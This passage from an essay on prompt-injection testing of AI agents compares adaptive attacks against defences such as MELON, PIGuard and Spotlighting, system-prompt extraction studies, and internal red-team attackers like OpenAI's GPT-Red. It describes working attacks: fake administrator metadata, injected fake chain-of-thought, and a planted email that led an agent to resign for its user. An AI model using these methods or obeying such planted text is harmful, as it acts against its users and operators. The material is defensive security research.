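| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | | 98% (learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | | 100% (learning) |
| StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions in data | | every case tested (learning) |
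| MetaSecAlign | does the same, and claims to protect agents | 5% | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI | filters text with a classifier | 15% | 90% (search) |
| PromptGuard | filters text with a classifier | 26% | 94% (search) |
| PIGuard | filters text with a classifier | 0% | 71% (search) |
| Model Armor | filters text with a proprietary detector | 28% | 90% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | checks that a detector model can still repeat a secret string | | every case bypassed (learning) |
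| MELON | runs the agent again on a dummy request and compares tool calls | 0% | 89% (search) |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo, and the Data Sentinel paper reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some adapted to it.

The defences failed less completely on other targets. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The Spotlighting figure doesn't fit that conclusion well, although they also report that single runs of the search vary a lot. The twelve defences they tested don't cover every kind. They left out those that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most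 of their scenarios.

### How much of the collapse came from knowing the defence

The same search also attacked models with no defence, where there was no defence to know about. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate rose from 30% with the fixed template to 100% with the search. With Spotlighting, it rose from 28% to 99%. Nearly all of that second rise would have happened without any knowledge of Spotlighting, so it reflects the use of a search instead of one fixed message.

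The number of attempts explains part of this. The template gets one try at each scenario, while the search succeeds if any of up to 800 messages works. But half of the search's successes against Spotlighting on Gemini came within 14 queries, or about two rounds of writing. An attack with a constant 1% chance per attempt would need 69 attempts to succeed half the time, so the messages must have been much more likely to work than that. Separating the effect of better writing from that of more attempts would require having the same model write 800 messages without feedback, and Nasr and colleagues report no such run.

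MELON is the only case with a direct comparison between an informed and an uninformed attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls, MELON treats them as the result of an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and a search with no information about MELON succeeded in 76%. When the search was given the paper and the implementation, it found a message that tells the agent to follow the malicious instruction only if its task is not a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

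Knowledge of the defence accounted for 19 points of the 72-point rise, and the other 53 came without it. Those 19 points are about 15 of the 80 scenarios, too many to attribute to the choice of scenarios, but they come from one defence, one model and a search whose results vary between runs. The knowledge mattered more in terms of protection, cutting the share of scenarios in which MELON withstood the attack from 24% to 5%.

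For the four defences that faced the reinforcement-learning attacker, there is no comparison with an attacker that lacked the design information. Training against Data Sentinel suggests, though, that the description of that defence was not enough without feedback. The attacker had the method section from the start, but its early messages failed. It succeeded after it found a few messages that partly worked and refined them.

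The human results support the same conclusion. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants had no information about the defences. But hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, and their pooled success rate doesn't show how much effort was needed. On the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. Participants who knew how MELON worked might have needed far fewer submissions.

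Another case shows how hard it is to separate an attacker's knowledge from its skill in using that knowledge. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer trusted instructions over those in data. GCG almost never succeeded, even with access to the weights. Their own attack also used the weights, but it searched for text that focuses the model's attention on the planted instruction, and it succeeded 75% of the time on one model and 57% on another. They also allowed 25 optimised tokens, up from 20 in the original evaluation, and found that a larger allowance helped GCG as well. They gave their attacker the entire prompt, which they concede is often unrealistic.

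A defence can also hold when the attacker knows about it. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against explicit rules outside the model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced the mean success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Because this is below the 4.2% for standard attacks, it may reflect the weakness of the attack, a single handwritten template, more than the strength of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with such rules being harder to beat than a filter.

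### Whether the design stays secret anyway

Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that designs leak. For AI agents, the best-studied part of the design is the system prompt.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent question 41 commercial models about their system prompts, with 20 attempts each, and reported success on every model. They counted an extraction as successful if different attempts gave similar descriptions of the prompt, which did not require checking the descriptions against the prompt itself. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules, and 68% had little beyond the model's identity and general principles of helpfulness and safety.

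Some of this text may never have been in a system prompt. The agent accessed the models through a developer interface, where the caller usually supplies the system prompt. The outputs of 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as the developer. A model can also produce consistent descriptions of itself based on its training.

Cases where the prompt is known from another source are better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions when asked directly. Text recovered from one of its subagents scored 0.94 for similarity, where 1 means the same meaning, against a prompt that others had extracted by decompiling the software. Text recovered from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published. Zheng and colleagues tested five production assistants, scoring 0.87 and 0.67 on the two whose prompts were in public source code and between 0.62 and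 0.68 on the three closed ones.

A similarity score in the 0.6s may mean the attacker learned little. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, ran six extraction methods on GPT-4o with 150 known prompts. One method averaged 63% on a comparable similarity measure but recovered only 5% of the prompts' key terms, such as identities, operations and constraints. The best method reached 75% similarity and recovered 31% of the key terms. A basic extraction attack also did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to over 4,000, and when the service showed only its final answer.

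Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helps only a little. In Zheng and colleagues' controlled tests on four frontier models, average similarity between the extracted and actual prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.68 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and to 0.59 with a full description of the extraction techniques.

Tool lists have received less attention. Li, Lin and colleagues show one case in which their method recovered all three of a stock-control assistant's tools and their purposes, but they selected that example, and their key-term score combines tools with everything else. Published work does not seem to include a separate recovery rate for tool lists on live services.

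These measurements support the claim that attackers often recover the gist of a prompt and sometimes its exact text, but not that prompts always leak. Long prompts and hidden outputs make recovery harder. When many users share a design, one good extraction is enough, because anyone can publish the result. Public repositories already collect leaked prompts, and Li, Lin and colleagues took some of their test cases from these repositories. Prompts also become public without any attack on the model, when vendors publish them or people decompile software that contains them.

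### What plays the part of the key

The main objection is that some facts are legitimately secret. An attacker who plants an email doesn't usually know the user's passwords, private data or next request, and a test that gives the attacker this information may measure a danger that no outsider poses.

Kerckhoffs's rule lets the defender keep the key secret, and Carlini and colleagues give two conditions a secret must meet to count as a key. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with what the model should have produced.

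By these conditions, a system prompt is part of the design, because queries can reveal it and any reworded version has to produce much the same behaviour. Tool schemas are also part of the design, since replacing them means changing the software. A password or access token qualifies as a secret if it never enters the model's context, where an attacker could extract it. Delimiters around untrusted text qualify only if the software draws new ones for every request.

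MELON works better while its dummy request is hidden, and the request is easy to reword, but rewording it would not make it serve as a key. The attacker who beat MELON only needed to know that the second run asks for a summary, and a reworded request would still ask for one. To serve as a key, the request would have to vary so widely that an attacker could not write one condition to cover every version.

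Data Sentinel has something close to a real key, the secret string that its detector must repeat. The successful attack did not need to contain this string. It defeated the defence by leading the target to do the wrong task while the detector still repeated the string correctly. During training, however, the attacker's score included how likely the detector was to produce the string, and a real defender would have no reason to reveal that probability.

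Private data is more like the message a cipher protects than like its key. A passport number is hard to replace, and the defence exists to keep it secret. The defence does not rely on that secrecy to work, so a test can withhold such data from the attacker without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, as the tests on Gemini did.

The user's task is harder to classify. It resembles a key because it changes with every session and the attacker usually cannot query for it. But people ask email assistants for a small number of predictable things, so an attacker can guess the task or write a message that works for most of them. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, attacks written without knowledge of the task did at least as well as those written for one known task.

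Even people who accept the rule disagree about whether to assume that an attacker knows a proprietary model's weights. Carlini and colleagues include the weights in what a fully informed attacker knows. The weights also fail the first condition for a key, since a company cannot cheaply train a replacement after a leak. Hofer and colleagues cite the same rule but assume that someone attacking a hosted model has only its text outputs.

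## The case for limiting the attacker to what an outsider could know

Other researchers want a test to estimate how often attacks would succeed against a deployed system, so they argue that the attacker should have only the information a real one would have. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page does not know which agents will read it, what their users will have asked for, or which defences will be running. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, adds that such an attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the page. These researchers can accept that a fully informed attacker gives an upper limit on the danger, but a limit of 95% does not help a company much if outsiders would succeed 5% of the time.

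*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that traces the cause of each tool call, defines this outsider strictly. Its "Realistic Attacker" knows nothing about the agent's architecture, the agent's defences or the user's task, and cannot see the agent's inputs and outputs because they are private to the user's session.

Other tests that aim at realism restrict the attacker less, or in other ways. Mao and colleagues hide the agent's private instructions and safety logic, but their attacker knows the task and which agent it faces, and can inspect the public tool interface. The attacker in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) has no access to the target's internals but can see the user's task and a description of the tool it is trying to make the agent call. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan limited injections to places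 that any malicious person could reasonably reach.

Realists also point out that a real attacker's failures may have consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the operator notices each failure with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 5%, this is 17%, compared with the 87% calculated earlier for an attacker that can make 200 attempts freely. However, $d$ may be close to zero in practice. An assistant that ignores a planted instruction may leave nothing for anyone to notice. An outsider can also subscribe to the same assistant, test attacks on a private account and read every reply.

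### AutoDojo's attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its test around such an outsider. The attacker can write in at least one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill. It tries to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for, or call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker has chosen. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence, if any, is running, so it needs one message that works across many requests.

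Suppose $n$ different user requests all lead the agent to read the same place. The score of a message $x$ is the number of these requests on which it works:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal on request $i$ and 0 if it does not. This is the universal objective from earlier, with successes in place of probabilities. The attacker sees only the total. Ma and colleagues argue that a real attacker could get this signal, because someone who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive, though not the attempts that failed.

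Success counts are better evidence of which message works in the test than they would be on a live website, because the test runs every message on the same requests. If one message succeeds three times and another succeeds once, that is evidence that the first is better. On a live page, the difference could mean only that more agents visited during the week the first message was up.

The search starts by scoring some existing attacks, including the fixed template from AgentDojo, and putting them on a leaderboard. It then repeats three steps six times for each goal.

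1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the top five entries and suggests why they scored as they did and what kind of defence might be active.
2. The same model writes one new message. It can revise a leading entry, combine two, or try a new style, and the program forces a change of style when recent attempts have stalled.
3. The program runs the agent, with its defence, on all $n$ requests and adds the new message and its score to the leaderboard.

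The program then returns the best new message. Six messages is a small budget, but each one must run on every request in the set, which can add up to about a hundred agent runs per goal.

Since the defence is active in every run, the attacker adapts its messages to it without ever learning which defence it is. He and colleagues would call this attack iterative-adaptive. The attacker also has some general knowledge of defences, because the model's instructions describe three broad families and the styles of message that tend to get past each. Ma and colleagues treat this as public knowledge. Their prompt also includes the exact tool calls the attacker wants and the condition for success. An outsider might not know those tool calls, so the attacker in the experiment has slightly more information than the outsider it represents.

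### Results by defence

The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model. They cover 389 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, in banking, workplace chat and travel. The last column is the share of users' tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
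| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | puts a warning before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text with delimiters | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | removes sentences that a classifier flags | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | does the same with another classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | does the same with another classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
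| DataFilter | has a model remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | checks tool calls against rules derived from the request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | checks actions against a plan derived from the request | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | plans from the request alone and checks where arguments came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

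An outsider's attack was enough to show that three of the four filters were weaker than the fixed template suggested. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed most of the template from the bill, leaving the agent nothing to act on. AutoDojo's version presented the attacker's account as an ordinary payment detail, with no sentence that looked like an instruction to an AI. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid.

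The last four defences restrict what the agent can do, so they do not have to recognise malicious text. They resisted attacks better, but with CaMeL the agent did much less useful work. For Progent and DRIFT, Ma and colleagues used a cheaper supporting model during the search than in the final measurement, so an attacker that searched against the real configuration might do better.

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the template it starts from, because the program must return a new message even if an old one scored higher. Against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded in 34.7% of cases and the template in 50.4%. A real outsider could use the template instead. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would succeed at least as often as one who chose the better of the two for each goal, so the AutoDojo column alone understates the risk from the outsider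 they describe.

The choice of model affected the results more than most of the defences did. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.7% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. PIGuard also looked less secure under AutoDojo than under fixed attacks on a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where the success rate rose from 0.0% to 8.2%. Ma and colleagues did not repeat their runs to measure variation, and say they draw conclusions only from large gaps.

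Against PIGuard, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDojo succeeded in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't tell how much of this gap is due to what each attacker knew, because the models differ, and the earlier search had up to 800 queries per scenario and could fit its message to one scenario at a time.

Restricting the attacker's information doesn't determine the success rate either. Ma and colleagues ran four other black-box attacks with the same number of target runs as AutoDojo. Against PIGuard, the best of the four succeeded in 18.1% of cases and AutoDojo in 28.0%. Against DataFilter, the rates were 5.7% and 33.4%. The budget was smaller than those attacks normally use, and two of them improved against nearly every defence when given their full published training. AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences.

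The success rate also depends on what users ask for. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests by how much the agent had to work out from the content it reads. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 31.1% when it named the action but the agent had to get details such as the payee from a document. When the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the rate was 54.2%, though that figure comes from only four user tasks. On a second benchmark, two of the three sets of tasks showed a similar pattern.

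The overall figure of 28.0% is therefore an average over one mix of requests. A company whose users mostly delegate open-ended tasks could face a much higher rate from the same attacker. To estimate real risk, a test needs realistic requests as well as a realistic attacker, and there is some reason to doubt that published work usually has both. Hossain and colleagues rated 85 papers on the security of AI agents, and the papers averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models but 2.9 for real-world applicability, the lowest of four criteria.

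### Penetration testing without inside knowledge

Security professionals have long tested computer networks from an outsider's position. In a penetration test, they attack an organisation's systems with its permission, using the methods of real attackers. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes an outsider scenario in which testers receive little more than the network addresses they may attack, and have to find everything else from public sources and their own scans. If the same people will also test from inside, they usually do the outside test first. Otherwise they would bring knowledge that an outsider lacks, which NIST says would "reduce the validity of the test".

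The guide also treats insiders as realistic attackers. In an insider scenario, the testers get the information that someone with their level of access would have, and they may have the access of a system administrator. NIST wants penetration tests to reproduce both the most likely and the most damaging attacks.

NIST also separates what the testers know from what the defenders know. In a covert test, senior management approves the attack but the IT staff do not know about it. This gives a better picture of everyday security, because the staff are not on alert. But the testers have to work slowly to avoid notice and usually find only the most basic weaknesses. Overt tests, which the IT staff know about, are cheaper and more common.

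For application software, the guide favours giving testers the source code when the aim is to find defects, because this is usually more efficient and cheaper. It recommends black-box tests for checking how components interact and how well the whole application handles threats. Reading the code cannot reveal defects in the interfaces between components, so black-box tests are still useful when testers have full information.

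NIST draws a similar distinction in the part of its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI that covers predictive models. It gives two reasons for analysing white-box attacks: to test a system against a worst-case adversary and to evaluate possible mitigations. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces available for normal use.

These rules do not settle what feedback an outsider should get in an injection test. Someone scanning a network sees how its machines respond, but someone who sends an email to another person's assistant may see nothing unless the attack succeeds.

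### Limited time and leaked designs

NIST warns in the same guide that testers work under time limits, whereas malicious attackers can take as long as they need. This is an objection to outsider tests, because an attacker with six months might work out much of what testers aren't told in a one-week test. Giving testers the design is an easy way to make up for the missing months, so people who favour full disclosure can defend it even if no outsider has the design today.

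The usual reply is to give the uninformed attacker more attempts. In the earlier example of an assistant with 50 tools, a tester could withhold the right tool's name and allow more attempts instead. Ma and colleagues found that the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.0% with two rounds of the search to 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. The gain is modest, but twelve rounds are far less effort than months of work. Extra attempts may also fail to replace knowledge of an unusual design such as MELON's.

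The other objection is that what outsiders know can change suddenly. A company may publish its code, an employee may leak it, or someone may extract the system prompt, as attackers often do at least in outline. A success rate measured while the design was secret then no longer shows how often the system's current attackers would succeed, and the developer may not know that anything has changed.

Defenders of outsider tests can answer that every success rate depends on assumptions about the attacker, and that developers should state those assumptions and test again when they stop being true. Narisetty and colleagues observe that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the assumed attacker. A developer can also run the same search twice, first without giving the attacker the design and then with it. The difference between the two success rates, which was 19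 percentage points for MELON, is an estimate of how much a leak would raise an attacker's success rate.

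## The case for giving the attacker more than any outsider has

Some developers give their test attacker information that no outsider could get, such as the target's hidden reasoning. They run the test to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, not to estimate how often real attacks would succeed. On this view, limiting the attacker to an outsider's knowledge wastes the developer's advantage over its adversaries. This goes further than Kerckhoffs's rule, under which developers assume that attackers know the design, since it may leak. An outsider who had the design still could not see how a hosted model reasoned in a particular run or which outputs it nearly produced.

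The argument treats security as a race. Suppose outsiders find a certain flaw at a constant average rate $a$ and the developer finds it, independently, at rate $d$. The chance that the developer finds it first is

$$\frac{d}{a+d}.$$

If outsiders together make ten times as many attempts as the developer, and all attempts are equally likely to succeed, the developer's chance of finding a flaw first is 1 in 11, or 9%. If inside information lets the developer find the flaw in a thirtieth of the attempts, that chance rises to 75%. Kaneko and Baldwin measured a reduction in attempts of roughly that size when their attackers could see more than the target's answers, although their attacks had other goals.

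### The attacker for the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker based on this argument. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent.

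While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI does not show these reasoning traces to outside users, and calls access to them an "asymmetric advantage" over external attackers.

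The traces should help most with long attacks. An injection that has to steer the agent through dozens of steps can fail at any of them, and a pass-or-fail signal doesn't show which. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated work found simple failures, such as a particular output or a single unintended tool call, while this attacker found harmful sequences that ran for tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

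In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from this programme and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025.

The announcement gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker that lacked the traces, so it does not show how much the reasoning contributed. It presents full use of inside access as a long-term aim. OpenAI lists three advantages it wants to exploit: white-box access to its models, a deep understanding of its defences, and computing power. The announcement describes an attacker that learns from written traces and does not mention gradients.

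### GPT-Red's access rules

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, comes with a much fuller account of what the attacker gets. Wallace and colleagues set these rules for indirect injections:

- **What it may change.** GPT-Red can alter one tool response or a small number of non-privileged files. If the target is searching the web, it can replace one search result. If the target is making slides, it can edit a downloaded market report. It cannot touch privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.
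- **Where and in what form.** The test usually fixes the position of the attack in advance. It may also require the text to match the tool's output format or stay under a certain length. Programs and language models check each attack and reject those that break the rules.
- **What it knows in advance.** It has its goal, and it usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of whatever it will alter.
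- **How often it may try.** It can query the target a limited number of times.
- **What it sees afterwards.** It sometimes sees the target's full trajectory after the injection, and often the token log-likelihoods as well.

Wallace and colleagues say that they tailored these rules to represent a realistic attacker. That description fits what GPT-Red can change and, for the most part, what it knows in advance, but not the feedback it receives. Someone who plants text on a web page does not see the token probabilities of the agent that reads it, and a full trajectory would normally include the reasoning that OpenAI hides from its users.

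No single label describes this attacker, which controls very little, knows a moderate amount, and observes more than an ordinary user could. Its access is black-box in Wallace and colleagues' terms and grey-box in Shi and colleagues'.

An attacker trained with this much help would also be useful to criminals. Wallace and colleagues restrict GPT-Red to internal use and keep it separate from the models that OpenAI deploys.

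### "Deliberately permissive" tests

Researchers outside the large companies can't give an attacker a closed model's hidden reasoning, but they can still give it more than a real attacker would have. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a program that works through a catalogue of 132 ways to phrase an injection. It writes one message for each, then reworks the ones that failed.

The attacker receives the user's current task and the goal of the attack. It is not given the system prompt or told which defences are running. After each attempt, it receives the outcome and a record of the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the visible replies, but no hidden reasoning. It also receives the document in which its message will appear, so it can match the style.

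Damianakis and Psounis call this setting "deliberately permissive". They note that real attackers rarely know the deployment they target and risk detection with every failed attempt, so their results favour the attacker and are not estimates of real-world risk. They chose the setting because it shows most clearly which weaknesses remain once a model resists standard attacks.

On Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent and fairly robust model, the fixed template from AgentDojo worked in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI's full search worked in 6. Few attacks succeeded even in this permissive test, so a more restricted attacker could leave the developer with almost no successes to study.

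The table compares these attackers with the outsider in AutoDojo.

| Attacker | What it can change | What it knows in advance | What it sees after an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo | text in at least one place the agent reads | the wanted tool calls, but not the user's task or the defence | how many requests the message worked on |
| AutoPI | text at the points the benchmark exposes | the user's task and the goal | success or failure, and the transcript without hidden reasoning |
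| GPT-Red | one tool response or a few files | the latest user message, the original content and the goal | sometimes the full trajectory, often token log-likelihoods |
| Atlas attacker | content the browser agent reads | OpenAI does not specify | the agent's full reasoning and actions |

AutoPI's attacker is closer to a real outsider than it might appear from the table, since someone testing attacks on their own account could see the same kind of transcript. That person would not know the victim's current task or have a checker that reports every success. The Atlas attacker sees information that no ordinary account would provide.

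Anthropic also uses a permissive setting. Damianakis and Psounis say they use "adaptive" as Anthropic does for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on coding and computer use. They connect the term with knowledge of the scenario and many attempts, which suggests that Anthropic's attacker had both. The comparison doesn't show whether that attacker also saw hidden reasoning or token probabilities. They also quote Anthropic's reason for using adaptive attacks, which is that a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

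Developers can also favour the attacker by testing a model without the additional safeguards that they apply in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of this kind, with the model acting as an agent in Claude Code and computer-use settings. Wallace and colleagues also left out system-level protections in one of their tests, and they warn that this inflates success rates compared with what real attackers would achieve.

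Such tests can still help compare models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. If both models faced the same attacker, that attacker doesn't have to be realistic for the comparison to be useful.

### Flaws that outsiders may never find

One objection is that some flaws may be discoverable only with inside signals. Such a flaw has $a = 0$ in the race described earlier. The developer is certain to find it first, but finding it prevents no attacks, and the developer could have used that time to look for a flaw that outsiders were about to discover.

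An attack that GPT-Red found shows how hard it is to identify such flaws. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that it could write text resembling the target's own chain of thought, which the target then treated as reasoning it had already done and acted on. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reported the same attack at about the same time, although the attack might seem to require inside access, since the attacker has to know what the target's reasoning looks like and OpenAI doesn't publish it.

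This flaw was therefore worth fixing. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks of this kind succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

One case cannot show how often outsiders rediscover what a privileged attacker finds. Cases of rediscovery are also the ones that become known, because outsiders cannot write papers about flaws they have not found. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether GPT-Red would have found the attack without seeing trajectories.

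The value of $a$ can also change. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models get better at reasoning and planning, and outsiders will have access to better models as well. An outsider may be able to find a flaw next year that only a privileged attacker can find now. This is a reason to fix such flaws, though it doesn't help decide which to fix first.

### Whether effort goes to the wrong fixes

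A privileged attacker can also lead a developer to spend effort on the wrong problem, for instance by finding mistakes in the test itself. In one of Wallace and colleagues' cases, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. An attacker that learns from a checker's verdicts will also learn the checker's errors, which are no use to a criminal because the checker exists only in the developer's test.

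An attacker may also keep finding the same flaw. When Wallace and colleagues trained early attackers against a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem.

Damianakis and Psounis found a similar pattern in other attackers. They sorted successful injections against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, into 34 techniques. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but its successes covered only 21 techniques, while AutoPI's covered 31. Over 99% of the reinforcement-learning attacker's successes involved a claim of authority. A model trained only on those successes would learn a great deal about false authority and much less about other kinds of attack. The comparison favours AutoPI, which writes its messages from the same catalogue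 that defines the 34 techniques. But AutoPI still covered more techniques when Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes. An independent model labelled the messages without being told which attacker wrote them.

Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after attacks clustered around two templates were added to a model's training. They also report that in Anthropic's work on Opus 5.5, training to recognise injections in tool results left early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

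These results are evidence against training on a narrow set of attacks, whatever information the attacker had. A privileged attacker could make the problem worse by finding one reliable attack sooner and then repeating it, but the developer can change what the attacker is rewarded for. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards its attacker for finding new techniques rather than new wordings of old ones. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had missed a weakness that the more constrained one found.

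OpenAI has some evidence that its fixes were useful outside GPT-Red's own tests. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for a public competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, which a human check showed to be a grading error. GPT-5.6 also resisted between just over half and 89% of the GPT-Red attacks that the team kept out of training, depending on the group. These groups included the whole domain of agentic coding.

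The competition result is more relevant because people wrote those attacks. But they wrote them for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on many other capability and safety tasks too, so the result does not show how much GPT-Red contributed. It also does not show whether attacks found with less information would have produced the same improvement. OpenAI also directs its work towards likely threats by updating its automated tests with techniques it sees real attackers using.

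### What the finished attack needs in order to work

Supporters of privileged access reply that an attack found using inside signals can work without them. The attacker may have used reasoning traces and token probabilities to write an email, but anyone could send that email.

The best demonstration is an attack on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which can talk to customers on Slack, change prices and order stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it, in which GPT-Red could send attacks and observe the agent's tool calls. After trying many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's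 order.

The attack used fabricated metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red needed the simulation to find a version that worked, but a customer who already had the text could presumably have sent it without one. But the case involves only one agent, and Wallace and colleagues do not report how many messages the live agent received or how well an attacker would have done without the simulation.

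The reply is less convincing when the final message contains something the attacker learned from inside. For the email assistant, that could be the exact name of a tool, the user's current request or the passport number itself. Wallace and colleagues show GPT-Red using repeated queries to narrow down a secret PIN the target was supposed to protect. If an attacker put a PIN learned this way into its final message, the message would fail on any system with a different PIN. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each attack on conversations and secrets the attacker had not seen.

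Before fixing a flaw found with inside help, a developer can check whether the attack still works when the task, the secrets and the wording of the conversation change. It can also check whether an attacker limited to an outsider's information can find the same flaw, or a close variant, if allowed more attempts. If the answer to both is yes, the flaw deserves attention first. A flaw that the limited attacker misses may still matter, because a finite search cannot prove that no outsider will ever find it, and once one person publishes the attack text, others can copy it.

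## How much it helps to know the system prompt, the task and the defence

Anyone deciding what to tell a test attacker would want to know how much each piece of information raises its success rate. The direct test is to run the same attack program on the same scenarios with the same budget, once with the information and once without it. Few researchers have done this. Most published comparisons also change something else, such as the format of the attack or the feedback, so they give only a rough idea of how much the information itself contributes.

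### The names of the user and the model

*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, includes an early and fairly clean experiment of this kind. The benchmark's fixed template is written as an important message from the user, with instructions to carry out the attacker's task before the original one. It normally addresses the model by name and gives the user's real name. The experiment varied these two names on 629 cases, with GPT-4o as the agent.

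When the attack used only "the model" and "the user" instead of names, it succeeded in 45.8% of cases. With both names correct, it succeeded in 47.7%, a difference of 12 cases that could easily be chance. The rate fell to 23.2% with a wrong name for the user and to 23.7% with a wrong name for the model.

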